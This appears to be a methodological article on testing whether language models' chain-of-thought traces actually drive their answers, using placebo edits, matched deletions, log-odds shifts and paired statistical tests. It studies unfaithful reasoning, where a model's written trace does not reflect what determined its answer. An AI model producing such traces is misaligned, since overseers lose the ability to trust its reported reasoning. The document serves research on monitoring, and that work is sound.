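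### When detection fails on wrong answers

Methods for detecting unfaithful traces also do worst when the answer is wrong. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* compared such methods with human judgements of 1,303 traces from *FaithCoT-Bench*.

| Answer | Labeled faithful | Labeled unfaithful | Share faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 682 | 107 | 86% |
| Wrong | 281 | 233 | 55% |
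| All | 963 | 340 | 74% |

More than two-thirds of the unfaithful traces (69%) end in a wrong answer. A researcher who looked only at correct answers would report that 86% of traces were faithful, 12.5 points above the figure for all of them. *FaithCoT-Bench* itself describes the association between correctness and faithfulness as weak, but it is strong enough to produce a gap of this size. (The benchmark's paper gives different counts, with 605 faithful traces among 790 correct answers.)

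The study measured how often each method ranked a random unfaithful trace as more suspicious than a random faithful one. Guessing would score 50%. Ranking traces only by whether their answer was wrong scores 70%, and none of the automated metrics did better. A method can therefore appear to detect unfaithful reasoning when it mostly detects wrong answers.

Separating correct from wrong answers removes that advantage. On correct answers, three of the metrics reached 63% to 67%, though the researchers had to reverse the direction of two of them. On wrong answers, no metric was detectably better than chance, but the samples were too small to rule out modestly better performance. GPT-4o-mini, which read and rated each trace, did better than the metrics, but it also scored higher on correct answers (83%) than on wrong ones (68%).

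The metric that removes one step at a time scored 33% on traces with correct answers, which is worse than guessing. Among these traces, it gave the faithful ones an average score of 0.23 and the unfaithful ones 0.41, although a higher score should mean greater faithfulness. The researchers attribute this to the ability of a model that really solved the problem to work out a missing step again, so that its answer barely changes. This is false independence, and here it affects the traces that human readers trusted most.

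These labels are subjective, and the annotators could probably see whether each answer was correct. They may have been quicker to call a trace unfaithful when its answer was wrong, which would inflate both the 69% and the 12.5-point gap. This bias less easily explains why the metrics fail within the group of wrong answers.

### From arithmetic to ordinary language

Pan and Pan's evidence for a selection gap comes entirely from arithmetic. The circuits were too easy to produce a gap. GLM-5.3 solved 99.5% of them, and DeepSeek-v4-flash solved all ten circuits in a test where each had 300 logical operations. In a small trial with graphs, only 3 of 20 edited problems received a readable answer.

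Their edits also change the question rather than the model's trace, so, like paired prompts, they can't show which written step mattered. Kudo and colleagues used computed answers to test the trace itself. They ran a model on two arithmetic problems with different answers, such as 6 and 7, and copied internal activations from one run into the other. They counted how often the model switched to the other problem's answer. Replacing activations in the written steps often caused the switch, while replacing those in the question had little effect. But the problems used only single-digit numbers and a fixed format, and Kudo and colleagues say realistic tasks in natural language still need testing.

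*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language with tasks where a fixed rule converts an intermediate structure into the answer. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking the items of a rubric true or false, and the grade is the sum of the points. If a researcher flips an item, a program can compute the new grade. The other tasks use a checklist for judging a claim, a query for checking a statement against a table, and a step-by-step record of a short program's variables. Somov and colleagues kept the question fixed and edited the structure the model had written. They put errors into correct structures and repaired wrong ones, so they didn't need to filter by correctness.

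The 12 models often failed to update their answers. On the claims, an average of 70% of verdicts matched the model's own checklist, but only 46% of cases matched both before and after the edit. The drop was smaller when the model could not easily get the answer without using the structure. Models gave the right grade only 27% of the time without the rubric, and Llama 3.1 70B's consistency fell just from 70% to 64%. A capable model can work out a short program's output directly from the code, and on those programs the largest Qwen3 model's consistency fell from 74% to 16%. As with inserted arguments, it is unclear whether such a model ignored the edited record or read it and gave the code more weight.

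Some failures may occur because the rule is hard to apply. When the models could pass the structure to a tool that computed the answer, the drop was usually below 3 points. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness was a calculation problem. But the tool also changes the task, because the model only has to copy the edited structure and its own answer no longer counts. The improvement therefore doesn't show how much of the original failure came from poor calculation and how much from a default answer based on the question.

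In all four tasks, a rule determines the answer once the structure is known, but most reasoning in ordinary language has no such rule. If someone removes one symptom from a diagnosis or one precedent from a legal argument, the conclusion may become less likely without becoming wrong, and no program can compute by how much. A researcher can then predict whether the conclusion should become more or less likely, but not the exact answer.

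## Building a test that controls for the default answer

A researcher can combine the controls from the earlier experiments into one test. The version below is for the common case in which a model has written a trace for each question and the researcher suspects that a certain part of the trace matters.

1. State the claim, and decide in advance which result would count against it.
2. Measure the template prior and the question-only prior by asking many times.
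3. Choose a target answer that the model doesn't already favour, and balance the targets across the options.
4. Write three versions of the trace. One has a real edit that leads to the target, one has a placebo edit, and one has neutral filler of equal length in place of the edited step.
5. Remove every statement of the answer from all three.
6. Run all three versions and the question alone on the same questions, with the same settings.
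7. Score every trace, including those that originally led to a wrong answer and those that never reach one.

### From the claim to the edits

"The model uses its reasoning" is too vague to test. For the triangle question, a testable claim is that the hypotenuse length in the trace affects the final answer. If so, changing that length from 13 cm to 16 cm should make the model favour C (33 cm) over the correct answer, B (30 cm).

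The claim should also specify how the model answers, because the format can change the result. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) had models write a trace from one version of a passage and then answer while shown a different version. gpt-oss-20b followed the current passage in 24.0% of these conflicts when it continued from its own thinking, and in 78.0% when it received the same trace in a new request.

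The next step is to measure the two priors. Suppose the model answers C in 10 of 100 samples when it sees only the question. Its true rate is then probably between 6% and 17%, which is precise enough for choosing a target. The template prior, measured with a null input that suits the task, helps explain that rate. If the model also answers C 10% of the time when the question has no content, the question-only rate may reflect only a preference for the letter C.

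The target answer should differ from the default, since agreement with a default is weak evidence. For example, *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) used a second model, trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations, to detect whether the first model was about to recommend walking or driving. The second model answered "drive" 83% of the time on unrelated text, so an answer of "walk" was much more informative than an answer of "drive".

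Targets should also be spread evenly over A, B, C and D, in case the model's letter preferences vary with the prompt. On yes-or-no questions, half the targets should be "yes", which lets the researcher separate sensitivity from bias. The samples used to choose the targets shouldn't be reused to calculate the score. Some targets will look unlikely only by chance, and their measured probability will rise in the next sample even if nothing has changed.

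For the triangle, the three versions could be:

| Version | Text of the trace |
|---|---|
| Real edit | The hypotenuse is 16 cm. The perimeter is the sum of all three sides. |
| Placebo edit | The longest side is 13 cm. The perimeter is the sum of all three sides. |
| Filler | The page has a wide margin. The perimeter is the sum of all three sides. |

All of them stop before the addition, so the model has no answer to copy. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) also cuts traces before the final derivation. Its filler is fluent text without reasoning, padded to an equal number of tokens.

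Longer edits need more rules. For logic problems, Han and colleagues also banned verdict words such as "thus" and "therefore" from their inserted arguments and required a neutral description at the end. Since a confident tone may itself change a model's answer, the placebo edit should be worded as confidently as the real one.

A model may also react to signs of editing. *ChainCheck* (2026) studies scores meant to show whether a chain of linked passages contains enough evidence. A baseline that used only the signs of editing scored 0.997. To control for this, the paper uses a crossed design that puts one of two names in an early passage and one of the same two in a later passage. The chain is intact only when the names match, so each name occurs in both intact and broken chains. Under this control, all 11 systems still responded to both the chain and the editing.

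A researcher can cross edits to a trace in a similar way. One edit leads to C, and another, which calls the perimeter the sum of the two legs, leads to A, 17 cm. Each edit serves as the placebo for the other's target. If editing itself makes the model less sure of B, both edits will have that effect, but only the first should favour C over A.

### The main score

The main score is the target's log-odds after the real edit minus its log-odds after the placebo edit:

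shift = ln(p_real / (1 − p_real)) − ln(p_placebo / (1 − p_placebo))

Suppose the model gives C these probabilities:

| What the model reads | Probability of C | Log-odds of C |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| Question and placebo edit | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| Question and filler | 0.12 | −1.99 |
| Question and real edit | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The shift is 0.85 − (−2.94) = 3.79, which means the odds of C were 44 times as high after the real edit as after the placebo edit.

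Measured from the question-only prior, the shift would be only 3.0. That comparison changes two things at once, because the real edit adds a trace as well as a false length. The placebo edit also adds a trace, so comparing the two edits isolates the change from 13 cm to 16 cm. The question-only prior isn't part of the main score at all. If the researcher subtracted it from both versions, it would cancel:

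(real − question only) − (placebo − question only) = real − placebo

It is still needed for choosing the target and interpreting the result.

We can use the filler to split the shift into two parts. Replacing the correct length in the placebo edit with filler raises the log-odds of C by 1.0, and replacing the filler with the false length raises them by another 2.8. The split is approximate because filler can itself disrupt the model.

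*REV* (2022) makes a similar comparison for written explanations, scoring each by the new information it adds to a vacuous one.

Suppose instead that C has a probability of 0.60 after the placebo edit and 0.70 after the real one. The model gives the target answer after the real edit, but it would have answered C anyway. A researcher who looked only at the answer after the real edit would count both this case and the previous one as successes. The log-odds rise by only 0.44, and the odds by a factor of 1.6, compared with 44 in the previous case. A shift this small on one question could easily be noise, but an average shift of this size over several hundred questions could be good evidence of a small effect.

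### When the model reveals no probabilities

If a provider withholds probabilities, the researcher must estimate them from repeated answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), which inserted hints into models' reasoning, collected 100 answers for each of 50 questions in every condition. The researcher also needs repeated answers when the model continues its reasoning after the edit, even if the provider reveals probabilities, because each continuation can lead to a different answer.

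The shift is the logarithm of an odds ratio, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give a simple way to estimate the uncertainty of an odds ratio. If the model gives the target in S of K samples, the plausible values of its true probability follow

Beta(1 + S, 1 + K − S)

The researcher draws a few thousand values from this distribution for each version, calculates the shift for each pair of draws, and keeps the middle 95% of the shifts. The table shows approximate results for 100 samples per version.

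| Target after placebo edit | Target after real edit | Shift from the raw shares | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 3.8 | 2.8 to 4.7 |
| 60 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.44 | −0.1 to 1.0 |
| 0 of 100 | 70 of 100 | Infinite | 4 to 9 |

The second interval includes zero, so with 100 samples, a rise from 60% to 70% could be due to chance. The data in the third row show that the shift is large but not how large. The upper limit depends mostly on the method's starting assumption that all probabilities are equally likely.

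With only five or ten samples per version, log-odds for single questions are too unstable to average. The researcher can instead compare the share of answers that match the target after each edit. This share is easier to estimate, but it depends more on the model's default answer.

Lowering the temperature would make the answers more consistent but less informative. At temperature zero, the model always gives an answer whose probability is 0.60 or 0.70, and never gives one whose probability is 0.05 or 0.45 if another option is more probable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, because it can bias the average score and increase the variation between questions.

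### Averaging over questions

The score for a set of questions is the average of their shifts. Each question serves as its own control, so the uncertainty depends on how much the shifts vary, and not on how much the questions differ in difficulty. If d_i is the shift for question i and n is the number of questions, Miller's standard error for paired differences is

standard error = standard deviation of d_i / √n

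The 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 200 questions, an average shift of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2.5, the standard error is 0.18 and the interval is 0.85 to 1.55.

Taking more samples per question helps only up to a point. In Miller's example, where answers are scored right or wrong and question difficulty is evenly spread, going from one sample per question to two reduces the variance of the average score by a third. Six samples reduce it by five-ninths. No number of samples can reduce it by more than two-thirds, so any further reduction requires more questions.

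Repeated answers to one question are also not independent evidence. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) has 4,622 observations but only 847 distinct questions, so its analysis resamples whole questions instead of single observations. Miller found that ignoring this grouping can make a confidence interval three times too narrow.

Miller's interval assumes that averages follow a normal curve, which Bowyer and colleagues argue is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations of a single model's accuracy, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The error at 100 questions is modest, but it makes results look more certain than they are. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals instead, including one for paired data.

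### Subtracting the flips that any deletion causes

A deletion test has no target answer, so the researcher compares two flip rates. Suppose removing the relevant step flips 40% of answers and removing an irrelevant step of equal length from the same trace flips 31%. Only the difference of 9 percentage points is attributable to the relevant step's content, whereas the researcher would have reported 40% without the control.

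Zheng compares deleting necessary steps with deleting inert ones, and matches the deletions by difficulty, position and length. The matched deletions usually come from different questions, so, as Zheng warns, the matching can't rule out differences between the questions. Using a control step from the same trace avoids this problem.

*REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a same-question control on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several passages. Three current models averaged 87.4% accuracy with all the passages, 65.4% with one relevant piece of evidence removed, and 87.3% with an equally long piece of background text removed instead. Nearly all of the 22-point loss therefore came from the missing evidence. Deletions from a reasoning trace may be more disruptive, since reasoning models normally work with complete traces, and measuring the difference requires a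 control.

Whether the 9-point difference could be due to chance depends on how often the two deletions affect the same questions. The table shows one possibility for 400 questions.

| | Irrelevant deletion flips the answer | Irrelevant deletion doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant deletion flips the answer | 90 | 70 | 160 (40%) |
| Relevant deletion doesn't | 34 | 206 | 240 |
| Total | 124 (31%) | 276 | 400 |

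In McNemar's test, only the differing pairs count. If b answers flip only after the relevant deletion and c flip only after the irrelevant one, the statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (70 − 34) / √104 = 3.5

A difference this large would occur by chance about 4 times in 10,000 (p = 0.0004). For the interval, *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives the standard error in terms of the same counts:

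standard error = √[(b + c) − (b − c)² / n] / n = √(104 − 3.24) / 400 = 0.025

The difference is therefore 9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.1 to 13.9. Treating the two flip rates as if they came from different questions would give a wider interval, from 2.4 to 15.6.

The 9 points are a net figure, so the model may not have used the step on exactly 9% of questions. If disruption and lost content flip answers independently, losing the content must flip 13% of answers by itself, because 1 − 0.69 × 0.87 = 0.40. The net figure is lower because disruption would have flipped some of those answers anyway. The subtraction also assumes that both deletions are equally disruptive, which is plausible because they are the same length, but not guaranteed.

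### Choosing a paired test

With 100 questions, the same flip rates are much weaker evidence. If b is 18 and c is 9, the interval runs from −1.0 to 19.0 points, and the p-value depends on the version of McNemar's test.

| Version | p-value |
|---|---|
| Standard, as above | 0.083 |
| Mid-p | 0.087 |
| Exact | 0.122 |
| With continuity correction | 0.124 |

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared these versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact and continuity-corrected versions were so cautious that they often missed real differences, and the paper advises against both. The standard version produced slightly too many false alarms in 29% of scenarios, although its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5.4% when it should have been 5%. The mid-p version never exceeded 5% and was almost as good at finding real differences.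 It takes the exact p-value and subtracts the probability of the observed split:

mid-p = exact p − C(b + c, b) / 2^(b + c)

Here C(b + c, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from b + c. (When b equals c, the researcher subtracts half that probability from 1 instead.)

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free Python library for paired tests, intervals and repeated samples. The library uses the exact version of McNemar's test when fewer than 25 pairs differ and the continuity-corrected version otherwise. Fagerland and colleagues reject both versions. The library's permutation test is equivalent to the exact version for this kind of data, so researchers who use the library would do better to calculate the mid-p value separately.

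For small samples, the Tango score interval is an alternative to the simple formula. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the equations. In the example with 100 questions, the Tango interval runs from −1.2 to 19.4 points, so the choice of method makes little difference here.

A comparison with very few differing pairs is inconclusive, whichever test the researcher uses. In one of Zheng's comparisons, five answers changed under one method only and none under the other only. The resampling interval excluded zero, but the exact p-value was 0.0625, and the mid-p value would be 0.031. If the two deletions have different effects on about a quarter of questions, as in these examples, the researcher needs about 250 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point difference.

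Showing that an effect differs between two models requires testing the difference itself. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tested one model at three stages of training on addition problems. Written reasoning significantly improved accuracy only at the last stage, by 6.2 points. But that gain was not significantly larger than the gain at the first stage, so these results don't establish that training increased the benefit.

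### Models that are already certain

An edit can influence a very confident model without changing any of its answers. Suppose the model gives the target a probability of 0.01% after the placebo edit, and the real edit adds 3 to the target's log-odds. The target's probability then rises to only 0.2%, so the model's answer stays the same, and 100 samples will probably not include the target.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports the predicted pattern. The more strongly a model already preferred an action, the less susceptible that preference was to inserted text (correlation −0.42). Controlling for how far the reasoning had progressed weakened the correlation to −0.18. This correlation doesn't show that confident models give their reasoning less weight, because the same shift in log-odds changes fewer choices when the model starts out more certain.

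If the provider reveals probabilities, the researcher can still measure the shift, though small errors have a large effect at this end of the scale. Otherwise, the best remedy is to use harder questions or a stronger argument for the target. The report should state how many questions were too one-sided to measure. If the researcher drops them without reporting it, the remaining questions will make the model look more dependent on its trace than it is.

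### Traces that run out of tokens

Jo's study shows how unfinished traces can produce a false result. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Without thinking, the model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of answers, depending on the instructions.

With thinking and a limit of 1,024 tokens, the rate appeared to fall to between 45% and 95%, but this benefit disappeared when Jo repeated all the thinking runs with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Every run then finished, and the rate was 85% to 100%. At the lower limit, 35 of the thinking runs had no answer and were counted as "not wrong". In 31 of those, the limit had cut the model off in the middle of its reasoning.

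For example, if 11 of 20 runs end in "walk" (the wrong answer), one ends in "drive" and eight never finish, the model is wrong in 55% of all runs but 92% of those that reach an answer.

Dropping unfinished runs isn't a general solution, because they tend to differ from finished ones. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), with a 512-token limit on school mathematics problems, accuracy was 99.0% for finished traces and 31.8% for unfinished ones. Harder problems probably need longer traces, so keeping only finished traces selects easier problems, much as filtering by correctness does. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) truncated traces to follow how a model's interpretation changed. It had to drop 1,163 traces from one model because they gave no valid answer at some point, so it bases its main claim on other models, whose traces were nearly complete.

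The first remedy is a higher token limit, but no single limit suits every model. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that a 4,096-token limit still cut off Qwen3-32B on 59.7% of graduate-level science questions, compared with 0.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. The paper therefore reports results for all questions, for the questions each model finished, and for the questions every model finished. In an edit test, the third group would be the questions the model finished in every version. If the results for the three groups disagree, the unfinished traces are affecting the outcome.

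The researcher can also calculate the best and worst cases for unfinished runs. Suppose 100 runs after the placebo edit produce the target 5 times and another answer 80 times, while 15 never finish. If those 15 had finished, the target's share could have been between 5% and 20%. If all 100 runs after the real edit finish and 70 give the target, the shift in log-odds is between 2.2 and 3.8, so the unfinished runs can't account for it.

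Pan and Pan made a similar check, first counting missing and unreadable answers as failures to respond to an edit and then repeating the analysis without them. The gap between filtered and unfiltered scores shrank for all four models but remained positive. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* develops a method for estimating the paired difference from incomplete data, which can help if many pairs have only one usable answer. No such method can fully replace the missing answers if they are missing for reasons related to what they would have been.

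### When the question-only prior is knowledge

Subtracting the question-only prior from the result with a trace shows how much the trace adds, but it is wrong to treat that prior as a bias and remove it from the model's answer. If the model correctly gives the perimeter as 30 cm from the question alone and the trace changes almost nothing, removing the prior would remove most of the support for the correct answer.

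| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 4% | 90% | 3% | 3% |
| With trace | 4% | 90% | 4% | 2% |
| With trace, divided by question only and rescaled | 25% | 25% | 33% | 17% |

The "corrected" answer is C, although the model gives B a probability of 90% with or without the trace. The division has removed all the model's information about the triangle and left a difference of one percentage point, which could be noise. To correct for letter habits, the researcher should divide by the template prior instead.

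The same subtraction can mislead when used to compare models. If a trace raises the probability of the correct answer from 90% to 95% for one model and from 30% to 95% for another, the log-odds rise by 0.75 and 3.8. The second model needed the trace more but didn't necessarily use it more. The first model may have relied on every step and gained little because the steps repeated what it already knew, and Bayes' rule doesn't count the same evidence twice. Comparing a real edit with a placebo edit better tests whether the first model uses its trace, because the real edit contradicts what the model knows.

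A researcher can also write questions that the model can't answer from memory. Tao and colleagues did this by renaming the people and places in the MuSiQue questions, rewriting the evidence, and adding complete but incorrect chains of facts that led to other answers. Among cases the models had got right, removing a piece of evidence prevented a correct answer in 27.4% with the original questions and 94.4% with the new ones. The new names probably explain only part of the increase, because the competing chains also made it harder to guess from incomplete evidence.

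### Matching the design to the claim

Li and colleagues show why a researcher can't substitute one design for another. In their conflict questions, gpt-oss-20b followed the current passage 24.0% of the time in one format and 78.0% in the other. On the same questions, accuracy without the trace fell by 4.7 points in both formats. A deletion test alone would have missed the large difference in how the model resolved conflicts.

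The traces in their conflict test stated their conclusions, so a model that followed an outdated trace may have copied the conclusion without using the steps. For two of the models they tested separately, the last line alone was nearly as useful as the whole trace. The table lists the claims each design can support, assuming the researcher has removed stated answers where necessary and used the controls above.

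| Design | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The model can, or can't yet, give its final answer at this point in the trace | Whether the model uses a trace it doesn't need |
| Whole trace against filler | The trace's content as a whole affects the answer | Which step matters |
| Relevant against irrelevant deletion | A step's content affects the answer while the other steps remain | Whether the model used a step that it can easily reconstruct |
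| Real against placebo edit | A particular statement moves the answer in the predicted direction | Whether the trace discloses everything else that influenced the answer |
| Resampling a sentence | The sentence changes where the later reasoning leads | The role of sentences the model almost always writes |
| Trace against current evidence | The answer follows one source more than the other when they conflict | Whether the model used the steps or only their conclusion |
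| Paired or edited questions | The answer responds to the question's content | Whether any written step affects the answer |
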